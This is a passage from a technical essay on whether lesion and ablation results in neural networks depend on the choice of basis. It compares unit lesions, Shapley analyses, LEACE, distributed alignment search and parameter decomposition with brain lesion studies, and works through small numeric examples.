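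It is less clear that a rotation changes the algorithm. A stereo recording can store the left and right channels, or their sum and difference, and a player can recover the same sound from either pair. These could be called two algorithms, since they store different numbers and losing one channel has different effects, or a single algorithm written in two coordinate systems.

Sun and Toneva's measure would treat two networks that differ by a rotation as the same, but only because they chose one that ignores linear transformations. They also adopt a principle similar to premise 4: two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A sceptic can therefore replace "computation" with "algorithm" in the original argument. Even if rotated networks implement the same algorithm, lesioning their units still gives different results.

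A defender of unit lesions who argues that rotated networks implement different algorithms needs a reason to count rotations, but not rescalings, as changes of algorithm. Different intermediate values are not enough, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by ten also changes those values. If that produced a new algorithm too, findings about an algorithm would apply to hardly any other network. ReLU layers provide a reason, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and in the same way at every positive scale, but linear layers provide no comparable one.

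Fixing the basis does not settle which algorithm a network uses either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. They tested an algorithm by changing its intermediate values and the matching activations in the network, then checking whether both gave the same output. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Several subnetworks also reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and they could interpret the neurons of a single subnetwork as different sets of logic gates.

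Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. It might be enough for an explanation to predict or help control what the network does. By this standard, premise 4 is too strict, because a unit lesion result correctly predicts what the same lesion will do to the same network. However, the result does not support predictions about another network that computes the same function.

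### Units as parts

A petrol car and an electric car can make the same journey, but only the petrol car needs a fuel pump. Removing the pump and seeing the car stop still teaches us something about how petrol cars work. If the units of a neural network are parts in the same sense, premise 4 would rule out good findings about mechanisms.

Biological neurons are parts in this sense, because each is a separate cell that can die while its neighbours survive. A researcher can describe the firing rates of two neurons by their sum and difference, but no cell's death would remove the sum and spare the difference. The effect of losing one neuron is therefore a fact about the animal and does not depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates.

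The case for artificial ReLU neurons is weaker but still reasonable, because the network applies a separate nonlinear operation to each. It is weakest when they form the cancelling pairs described earlier, which pass on a signal in any basis. There is hardly any case for the coordinates of a linear layer. In a linear network with two weight matrices, we can replace W₁ and W₂ with the single matrix W₂W₁, which keeps the function the same but removes the hidden units. A computer does store a separate number for each hidden unit of the original network, but it would do so in any other basis too.

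The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are an intermediate case. We cannot merge the whole stream into one matrix, because nonlinear blocks read from it and write to it. The stream is therefore a real part of the mechanism, even though nothing in the architecture picks out its individual coordinates.

### Tolerance of noise in the weights

Coordinates can matter for things other than the function a network computes. Someone who plans to delete unit 5 to save memory needs to know how this will affect their network, not an equivalent one. Rounding and further training with Adam also treat coordinates separately, as the outliers in the residual stream illustrate. Unit lesions can therefore provide evidence about how a network responds to damage or change, even if premise 4 is true.

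If only some bases made a network robust, robustness might also explain why a network has the units it has. Braun and colleagues tested this idea by asking which of the many equivalent versions of a linear network best tolerate noise. They considered a network with weights W₁ and W₂ that fits its training data as well as possible, and added independent random noise to every weight. Noise in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so it does more damage when the outgoing weights are large. Noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, so it does more damage when those are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, apart from a constant, proportional to

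‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The networks that tolerate this noise best are those with the smallest sum among all that solve the task.

Braun and colleagues prove that this condition determines the dot product between the hidden activations of any two training inputs. The activations can still rotate. Noise in the inputs, by contrast, affects the loss only through the product W₂W₁, so robustness to it leaves the hidden activations almost arbitrary. Good performance on new data also leaves them almost arbitrary.

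The copying network, whose inputs have variances 9 and 1, shows what freedom remains. Suppose the noise is scaled so that its cost is the average squared length of the activation vector plus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. If every weight matrix is the identity, the cost is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Dividing unit 1's activation by √3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by √3 reduces the cost to 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8, which is the minimum. A rotation of the hidden axes keeps the cost at 8, because it changes neither the length of the activation vector nor the sum of the squared outgoing weights. But it does change the effects of lesions, measured here as the mean squared error on each output:

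| Network with the lowest cost | Cost of weight noise | Lesioning unit 1 (y₁, y₂) | Lesioning unit 2 (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 8 | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Axes turned by 45 degrees | 8 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

Both networks tolerate noise equally well, but only one shows a double dissociation. Robustness to noise rules out the nearly parallel axes that make lesion effects grow without limit. This narrows the range of possible lesion results but doesn't determine which one occurs.

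If a layer has more units than the task needs, the number of units that carry a signal is also undetermined. One unit can carry the whole signal, or n units can each carry 1/√n of it and have 1/√n of the outgoing weight. The loss is the same either way, but lesioning one of the n units removes only 1/n of the signal that reaches the next layer.

Braun and colleagues found similar differences in the ReLU digit classifiers described earlier. The rescaled, duplicated and otherwise enlarged versions tolerated weight noise less well than the originals. With almost no noise, all versions had the same error on test images.

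They also made a version in which they changed only the weights for input directions that never occur in the data, such as a pixel that is black in every image. This version tolerated weight noise as well as the original did, but it was more sensitive to input noise, because that noise includes directions that the data lacks.

The experiment supports the idea that equivalent ReLU networks differ in robustness, but it does not show that a single neuron is more robust than copies of it. Each duplicate in the experiment kept the original's full incoming weights and had half its outgoing weights. If two copies instead each have the original's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights multiplied by 1/√2, together they have the same total squared activation and total squared outgoing weights as the original. They should then tolerate small amounts of noise about as well as the original, yet lesioning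 one copy removes only half the contribution.

### How interactions mislead lesion studies

Brain researchers have long criticised lesion inference for a different reason, which is that brain regions interact. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (Young, Hilgetag and Scannell, 2000) examined how the connections between regions shape the effects of local damage, and found that the usual rules of inference can attribute a function to the wrong structure. Young and Scannell, in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference*, note that some experiments contradict even double dissociation, which many researchers regard as the gold standard.

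The best-known example is the Sprague effect. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, but then damaging the opposite superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, can partly restore it. This recovery suggests that part of the impairment came from activity elsewhere that the cortex had kept in balance. A researcher who had seen only the effect of the cortical damage might conclude instead that vision depends on the damaged cortex.

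Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two neurons can do a job, lesioning one has no effect and both seem unimportant. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, addressed this by lesioning several neurons at once. Their method gives each neuron i a contribution cᵢ, adds up the contributions of the neurons left intact, and uses a fitted function f to predict the network's performance:

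predicted performance = f(sum of cᵢ over the intact neurons)

It fits the contributions and f to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The function f never decreases, but it doesn't have to be a straight line, so it can capture some cases in which the effect of a joint lesion differs from the sum of the effects of single lesions.

They tested the method on a network of ten neurons designed to be difficult to analyse. Lesioning single neurons did not reveal the importance of three redundant neurons. Another neuron's activity correlated well with performance but had no influence on it. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, the method identified the importance of all the neurons. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.9978 with the actual results.

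Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also measured how localised a task is by dividing the standard deviation of the neurons' contributions by its largest possible value. This index is 0 if all the neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. Three networks that had evolved to control simulated foraging agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47.

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a network of only 19 neurons more exhaustively, lesioning every neuron and every connection separately. An evolutionary algorithm had shaped the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Lesioning neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting just one of that neuron's 11 connections, its connection to itself, did more damage than any other lesion.

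Activity in neuron 0 selects the option "no action". An input neuron, numbered −4, excites neuron 0, and the self-loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player stands still. Also removing the input restores performance, as does removing neuron 0. Neither neuron 0 nor the input seems important when lesioned alone, but both are needed to explain what the loop does.

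Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They lesioned elements one after another in many random orders and recorded how much performance fell with each removal. An element's Shapley value is the average fall when it is removed. Suppose, to simplify, that the score is 0 if the loop is missing while the input is present, and 1 otherwise. Removing the loop lowers the score by 1 if the input is still present and doesn't change it if the input is already gone, so the loop's value is 0.5. Removing the input changes nothing if the loop is still present and raises the score by 1 if the loop is already gone, so the input's value is −0.5. Single lesions would give the loop a value of 1 and the input a value of 0. The real network followed the same pattern, with a large positive value for the loop and a negative one for the input.

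In studies of patients, most combinations of lesions never occur. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions. The study used data from 148 stroke patients, with 77 cases for the left side and 72 for the right. Calculating the Shapley values required scores for all 256 combinations on each side, so a machine-learning model was used to predict them.

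### Basis-dependence when every interaction is known

Lesioning every combination of units can in principle account for interactions between them, but equivalent networks can still give different results. In the copying network, we can calculate the effect of every combination exactly. Single lesions give errors of (9, 0) and (0, 1) in the original version, A, and (2.5, 2.5) each in the rotated version, B, while the double lesion gives (9, 1) in both.

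The Shapley value of unit 1 in B for the first output is the average effect of lesioning it over the two possible lesioning orders. Lesioning it first raises the error by 2.5. Lesioning it after unit 2 raises the error from 2.5 to 9, an increase of 6.5, so the average is 4.5. For the second output, the changes are 2.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5. Unit 2 has the same values by symmetry.

| Network | Shapley value of unit 1 (y₁, y₂) | Shapley value of unit 2 (y₁, y₂) | Localisation index for each output |
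|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 4.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The last column shows the index of Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, applied to each unit's share of the Shapley values for an output. A is as localised as possible and B is as distributed as possible, although they compute the same function and we have taken every interaction into account. Joint lesions show how a given set of parts works together, but the researcher still has to decide what the parts are. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge this when they describe the elements in a Shapley analysis of the brain as "arbitrarily defined".

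Brain researchers usually choose between physical divisions, such as cells, layers or regions. This choice can also change the result, since a large region may combine several functions. But unlike the hidden coordinates of a linear network, these parts exist whether or not anyone analyses them.

### Degeneracy in the brain

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures produce the same result. Degeneracy poses a problem for lesion studies similar to the one posed by two networks with the same function. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes two simulated versions of the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, which controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Their neurons have very different ion channels and connections but fire in almost the same pattern. Blocking one type of potassium channel might disrupt the rhythm in one version and have no effect in the other.

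Bernard concludes that the role of a current depends on the rest of the circuit, not that such experiments are uninformative. If animals differ in this way, the average effect of blocking the channel may describe none of them. He compares this to a faulty calculator that, when asked for a square root of 4, returns about 2 half the time and about −2 the other half. The average of its answers is roughly 0, which is not a square root of 4. Bernard recommends studying individuals in more detail and using models to find out which combinations of properties produce the same behaviour.

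Premise 4 would exclude the potassium channel from any account of how the rhythm arises, because another animal can produce the rhythm without relying on that channel. Few biologists would accept this, with good reason, because the channels are physically present in one animal and not in the other. The comparison with artificial networks is close when one network has four copies of a neuron and another has one, because the two networks contain different numbers of nonlinear operations. It is weaker when two linear layers differ only by a rotation, because the "different structures" may only be different descriptions of the same activity.

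### What each claim needs

The claim that a unit is necessary for a behaviour is easiest to support when it is limited to one unit in one network. The researcher has to show that the behaviour fails when the unit is lesioned, that other lesions of similar size do less harm, and that the failure is not caused by an unsuitable replacement value. This evidence would not show that the task requires such a unit, because an equivalent network may divide the same work among several units. That stronger claim would require the behaviour to fail after corresponding lesions in every network that performs the task.

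Even the weaker claim is difficult to establish in patients. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* discusses the patient H.M., who could form few new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and the tissue around it. The paper accepts his case as evidence that the region is crucial for new memories, but notes that lesion studies of patients cannot rule out differences that existed before the damage. Artificial networks avoid this problem because a researcher can compare the same network with and without the lesion. In both patients and networks, a lesion that causes no impairment does not mean that the part is uninvolved, as neuron 0 in the game-playing network shows.

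One harmful lesion is not enough to show that a computation is localised in a unit. The researcher also has to compare the unit with the others, include joint lesions, and give a reason, independent of the lesion results, for dividing the layer along these axes. For any single output of a linear layer, we can choose a basis in which one unit carries the entire output by pointing the first axis along the output's weights. Since this is possible for every linear layer, we learn nothing about a particular layer by finding such a basis. There is a better reason to use the units of a ReLU layer, and a comparison with random directions, like that of Zhou and colleagues, can test whether those units are unusual. Even then, the number of units that contribute to the computation may depend on splitting.

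A double dissociation shows that two behaviours can fail separately in the network under study, but not that they rely on separate processes. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that the usual interpretation relies on the extensively criticised assumption that the mind consists of modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

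A linear network can show a clean double dissociation even between two nearly identical outputs, such as

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + 0.01x₂

If one hidden unit computes y₁ and another computes y₂, lesioning either unit removes only its own output, even though both outputs depend almost entirely on x₁. In another basis for the same hidden layer, each lesion would affect both outputs. To infer separate processes, a researcher therefore needs evidence about what happens before the lesioned units and a reason to treat those units as parts. Not finding a double dissociation is also inconclusive, because lesions along other directions might dissociate the two behaviours.

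Single lesions cannot show that two parts are redundant, because the behaviour has to survive the loss of either part and fail when both are missing. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note that damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic when the same total amount of damage to one side has little effect. They found the same difference in simulated networks with distributed representations.

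If a system still works after losing either of two parts, this shows that it tolerates the loss of either one, but not that both perform the same process independently. Suppose a linear network answers "yes" if its output is positive, and that four hidden units each supply a quarter of the output. Any one of them is enough to give the correct answer, so the layer seems highly redundant. A rotation can put the whole signal into one unit, and lesioning that unit then removes the signal. The four-unit version tolerates the loss of units better, but it still contains only one signal, and equal, independent noise in every unit disturbs the output of both versions by the same amount. Showing that the network computes something twice requires evidence of two separate routes from the input to the answer.

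## Lesions that do not depend on the basis

The result of a unit lesion can depend on the basis because the researcher specifies the lesion by a coordinate. A researcher can instead use a rule that takes the activations and computes what to remove. If the rule gives the lesion Q in the original coordinates, it is equivariant, in the sense defined in the first section, when it gives MQM⁻¹ after a change of coordinates M. If this holds for every M in a group of transformations, the lesion's effect is invariant under that group.

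### Removing the difference between two class means

Suppose a layer's inputs fall into two classes, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. Let δ be the average activation vector of one class minus that of the other. The lesion

Q = I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

removes the component of every activation vector along δ.

A rotation R turns every activation vector h into Rh. The class averages turn with it, so their difference becomes Rδ, which has the same length as δ. In the rotated network, the rule therefore picks

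I − Rδ(Rδ)ᵀ/‖Rδ‖² = R(I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖²)Rᵀ = RQR⁻¹

which proves that the rule is equivariant under rotations.

For example, suppose the classes are equally common and have average activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2). The lesion moves the activation (4, 2) to (1, −1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts δ along the first axis and gives the same activation coordinates of about (4.24, −1.41). The lesion then moves it to about (0, −1.41), which is (1, −1) in the old coordinates.

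The proof works because rotations preserve lengths and have inverses equal to their transposes, which is not true of other invertible matrices. For an invertible matrix M, the rule gives MQM⁻¹ only if MᵀMδ is a multiple of δ, which is false for most M. If M multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the activation (4, 2) becomes (40, 2) and δ becomes (20, 2). Removing the component along (20, 2) leaves about (0.20, −1.98), or (0.02, −1.98) in the old coordinates, instead of (1, −1).

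An attention head's weights can absorb any invertible change of basis in its values, so the result of this lesion depends on the basis if a researcher applies it to the values. Applying it after the output matrix W_O avoids the problem, because the head's output in the residual stream doesn't change with the basis of its values. The weights can absorb only rotations of the stream itself once the normalisation gains are folded in.

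ReLU neurons allow rescaling too, so the lesion is also basis-dependent in a ReLU layer.

### Erasing a concept with whitening

A related method does work for all invertible changes. *LEACE* (2023) presents a way to erase a concept, such as grammatical number, from a layer's activations. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Of all the affine maps that make the averages equal, LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For two classes, the map is

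h → h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is equivalent to whitening the activations (giving them equal variance in every direction), removing a direction, and undoing the whitening. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates if the concept has two values.

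A change of coordinates M turns δ into Mδ and Σ into MΣMᵀ, so Σ⁻¹ becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹M⁻¹. M cancels in the products δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so LEACE subtracts the same multiple of Mδ in the new network as of δ in the old one. It is therefore equivariant under every invertible M. In the example above, suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 4. LEACE moves (4, 2) to about (1.38, −0.62). If the first coordinate is multiplied by ten, LEACE moves (40, 2) to about (13.8, −0.62), which is the same point in the new coordinates.

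LEACE also gives the same result if several copies replace a neuron. Σ then has no inverse, but LEACE needs only the pseudoinverse. LEACE subtracts the same amount from each copy, and the copies' outgoing weights sum to the original's, so the effect on the output is unchanged. But LEACE can give a different result if the network gains two cancelling neurons with a new activation. Their contributions to the output still cancel, but their activation may help to predict the concept, which changes how much of δ LEACE subtracts.

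LEACE does not depend on the basis, but it tests what the network does without linear information about a concept, whereas a unit lesion tests what a particular part contributes. Later layers may also recover the concept nonlinearly. Suppose a unit's activation is always 0 for one class, and is 1 or −1 equally often for the other. Both classes have an average activation of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but two ReLU neurons can still tell the classes apart by computing the absolute value.

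### Which methods suit which layers

All the methods in this table give the same set of effects when the units are only reordered. The other columns show whether this also holds for other changes that preserve the network's function.

| What the researcher removes | Rescaling units | Rotation | Any invertible change | Replacing a unit with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units, by zero or mean ablation | yes | no | no | no |
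| Principal components | no | yes | no | no |
| Difference of class means | no | yes | no | no |
| Linear concept information, by LEACE | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | no | yes, for an ideal dictionary | no | no |
| Whole heads or blocks, by mean ablation | yes | yes | yes | yes, for units inside them |

Principal components rotate with the activations. In the linear network that copies two inputs with variances 9 and 1, removing the first component gives an error of 9 on the first output and 0 on the second, in the original network and in every rotated version. If the two variances were equal, the data would not determine the components.

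A sparse autoencoder's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on its feature activations. Rotating its dictionary along with the layer's activations changes neither term, so rotating the best dictionary for the original network gives the best dictionary for the rotated one. Training may not find matching dictionaries, because it starts from random directions and often uses an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update to each coordinate separately.

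A change of basis inside an attention head cancels before the head's output reaches the residual stream, so the effect of lesioning the whole head does not depend on that basis. Mean ablation is safer than zero ablation here because the layer's output bias can offset a constant added to the head's values, which changes the effect of zero ablation without changing the network's function. However, a head can be replaced by two copies, each with half the output weights, without changing the function. Lesioning one copy then removes only half of the original head's contribution.

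No lesion in the table suits every layer. Unit lesions are invariant under the whole symmetry group of a ReLU layer with a fixed number of neurons, but not under that of the residual stream. Removing the difference of means is invariant under the whole symmetry group only in the residual stream.

### Measures of interaction between units

Shapley values account for joint lesions but still require a list of units. If a researcher lesions units in the last hidden layer and measures the mean squared change in the output, a unit's Shapley value is the average dot product of its contribution and the total contribution of all units. For example, if a single neuron computes y = 2ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) has a mean square of 1, the neuron has a Shapley value of 4. Splitting it into two copies with outgoing weights 5 and −3 gives values of 10 and −6, which also add up to 4. Splitting a neuron therefore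 changes the individual values but not their total. Rotations still change the values, as they did in the copying network.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose a score based on information instead of lesions. A neuron's vulnerability score is the information it adds about a target, such as the correct label, for an observer who already knows all the other neurons' activations. Dividing by the information in the whole layer gives

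vᵢ = I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ)/I(X; Y)

where Y is the target, X is the layer's activations and X₋ᵢ is all of them except neuron i's. If three neurons all hold the same copy of the target, each scores 0. If the target can only be worked out from all three together, each scores 1.

They tested the score on ten small digit classifiers, lesioning each neuron in three layers of five. The score and the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72. Most standard measures, such as weight size, did not consistently predict the damage. Training with dropout of one neuron per step reduced a layer's average vulnerability about a hundredfold, and lesions in that layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average.

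Rescaling a neuron does not change its score if the method for dividing its activations into discrete levels scales with it, but a rotation can. For example, suppose two independent inputs are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is the first input. If each hidden unit holds one input, the scores are 1 and 0. If one unit holds their sum and the other their difference, both scores are 0.5.

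Splitting a neuron into two copies reduces each copy's score to 0, because the other copy holds the same information. Lesioning either copy can still cause a large error, as it does when their outgoing weights are 5 and −3. Gutknecht and colleagues explain that an ideal reader could use the remaining copy, but a trained network with fixed weights may not.

### Learning which directions to replace

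Distributed alignment search finds directions by testing whether they play a given role in a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, do this with interchange interventions. They run a network on one input and replace part of its activations with values from a second input. They check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give for the first input if one of its variables were set to its value for the second. Interchange accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

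Geiger and colleagues give the example of a linear network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. One can test whether unit 1 stores p and unit 2 stores q by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing h₁ with its value on (1, 1). If they do, the answer should be "true", but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to p and q, and replacing the first coordinate in the same way gives 0.08, or "true". Geiger and colleagues conclude that the failure in the original basis was "spurious" because the choice of basis was arbitrary.

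For larger networks, the method learns the rotation. It multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, replaces a chosen number of the new coordinates, multiplies by the inverse matrix and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. For a network that judges whether (w = x) = (y = z), Geiger and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 100% with an algorithm that checks the two inner equalities first. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to replace.

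Rotating the layer does not change the best achievable accuracy, because the search covers all orthogonal matrices. Other invertible changes to the layer can affect it, because they alter which directions are perpendicular, and the method keeps everything perpendicular to the replaced directions fixed.

### When a learned direction misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can pass such a test without carrying the signal in the intact network. The paper's example is a linear network with one input x and three hidden units. The activations are (x, 0, x) and the outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Unit 3 seems to carry the whole signal, since unit 1's outgoing weight is zero and unit 2's activation is always zero.

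If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the component of its activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the value for x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if this direction carried the input. This happens because the intervention turns variation in unit 1, which does not affect the output, into activity in unit 2, which does.

Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, but they point out that rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the only unit that passes the input to the output. In this linear network, the distinction between the real carrier and the illusory one therefore also depends on the basis. Lesions cannot tell the two apart, because removing the component along either direction reduces the output to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that the distinction is firmer in a real model, where the corresponding change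 of basis would have to mix activations from different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which name came first, then measured how much replacing the activation along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

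| What they replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that the outgoing weights map to zero eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation vector slightly helped the model. When the researchers searched in a block with random weights instead, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The existence of such a direction therefore reflects the block's position in the network more than what the block has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming the results with other experiments.

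Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They also object that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one block among several could matter without changing the answer on its own.

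Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the three-unit network. The part of unit 3's direction that affects the output through the outgoing weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and intervening with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone accepts as genuine. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order.

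But both figures depend on using the readable part at its reduced length. If we first scale it to length one, as the usual definition of replacing a direction requires, both directions keep 100% of their effect, because only one direction can influence a single output. Scaling therefore does not make the problem worse in this example, as the reply states it would. With or without scaling, the test cannot identify the genuine direction in the small network. The drop in GPT-2 is better evidence because the block has many outputs, and the drop was much smaller in the residual stream.

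### Limits on the flexibility of the map

Searching over more kinds of map could make a method invariant under more changes of coordinates, but a successful match would then be weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still produce every output.

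In their experiments, flexible nonlinear maps matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the two-name task with 100% interchange accuracy, although those models could not do the task. Orthogonal maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Success with an orthogonal map is therefore informative, partly because such maps often fail. A researcher can check whether a particular success is informative by repeating the search in an untrained copy of the network.

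Asiaee avoids learned maps by comparing the units kept after pruning with the same units in the original network. This removes the risk of an overly flexible map, but reintroduces the assumption that units are the right parts to divide the network into.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach removes parts of the weights instead of parts of the activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, both from 2025, express a network's weights as a sum of components. Only a few of these components should matter for any one input.

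In the attribution-based method, each component is a full set of weights, which can span several layers, and the components must sum to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates each component's effect from gradients, and the few components with the largest estimated effects must reproduce the output alone. The method also penalises the singular values of each component's matrices, which favours simple components. The stochastic method splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. It learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input, then scales down the less important pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

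A change of basis that turns the incoming weights W₁ into MW₁ also turns the component uvᵀ into Muvᵀ. Removing this component leaves M(W₁ − uvᵀ), which is the original lesioned matrix in the new coordinates. Every decomposition of one network therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same lesion effects.

The methods are equivariant only if their training objectives also give the two decompositions the same score. The gradient estimates are the same for both, since M cancels. Rotations don't change the attribution-based method's penalty on singular values, but rescalings can. The stochastic method has no such penalty, so its objective could in principle stay the same under every invertible change of basis if the pieces add up exactly to the original weights. During training they add up only approximately, and the usual squared error depends on the basis.

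Parameter decomposition can also handle split neurons. Suppose a neuron with outgoing weight 2 is split into two copies with outgoing weights 5 and −3. A single component can contain both weights, and removing it removes 2ReLU(x), just as lesioning the original neuron would. The objective favours a single component because two separate ones would both be needed whenever the neuron is active.

It even works on the ReLU network that copies its inputs in an arbitrary basis R. One component can contain all the incoming weights that read x₁, and another those that read x₂. Removing the first changes the output for (4, 2) to (0, 2) whatever R is, whereas lesioning neuron 1 gave (0, 2) or (1, −1), depending on R. But these components score better on the objective than the alternatives only if the inputs are often active separately. If both are always active, components that read rotated combinations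 of them score just as well. In a large network, training may also fail to find the best decomposition.

### Converting networks to a standard form

Researchers who want to keep lesioning units can first convert each network to a canonical form, which is the same for all equivalent networks. For ReLU neurons, they can rescale each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. A neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and its rescaled version with weights of 30 and 0.2, both end up with weights of √6, about 2.45. Clamping neurons to a constant, adding fixed noise or ranking neurons by variance then gives the same result for both.

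In a linear layer, the axes can come from the singular value decomposition of W₂W₁. For an attention head's values, they can come from the same decomposition of the product of the output and value matrices. The axes are unique, up to sign, if the nonzero singular values all differ, but if two are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn the axes by a large angle. In the copying network the singular values are equal, so the decomposition does not determine the rotation. The principal components of the inputs would determine it, since their variances are 9 and 1. The two methods can give different axes even when both are well defined. Each then makes unit lesions invariant, but the results differ, and invariance gives no reason to prefer either.

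Rescaling and rotating do not merge copies of a neuron. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm merges exact copies in tanh networks with one hidden layer, and the same step works for two ReLU neurons if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Trained networks may instead contain near-copies, so the researcher must decide how similar two neurons must be before merging them. The lesion results then apply to the merged network, which may be more fragile than the original trained network.

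### Repeating a lesion in equivalent networks

The other remedy is to measure how much the result depends on the basis:

1. List the function-preserving changes that the layer allows, including splits.
2. Apply randomly chosen changes to make several equivalent networks, and check that their outputs agree up to rounding error.
3. Repeat the whole study in each one, including the choice of what to lesion.
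4. Report the range of results alongside the original one and, if the study selects units, the agreement expected by chance.

Asiaee ran a test of this kind on rescaled networks and found that variance-based pruning kept the same units barely more often than chance. The test must repeat the choice of units, because rescaling does not change the effect of zero-ablating a given unit.

In the copying network, lesioning unit 1 gives an error of 9 on the first output. Over uniformly random rotations, this error averages 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 and a range from 0 to 9. Removing the first principal component gives an error of 9 under every rotation.

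The range also depends on how the researcher draws the random changes. Rotations have a natural uniform distribution, but scale factors and general invertible matrices do not, so the researcher has to choose limits and report them. Splitting is the hardest case because it allows lesion effects of any size. Zero ablation of ReLU neurons will pass the test perfectly if the test leaves out splits, which could give false confidence. Including splits can reveal the problem but cannot determine which split is right. Lesioning all the copies together gives the same result for every split, but the researcher first has to recognise them as copies.
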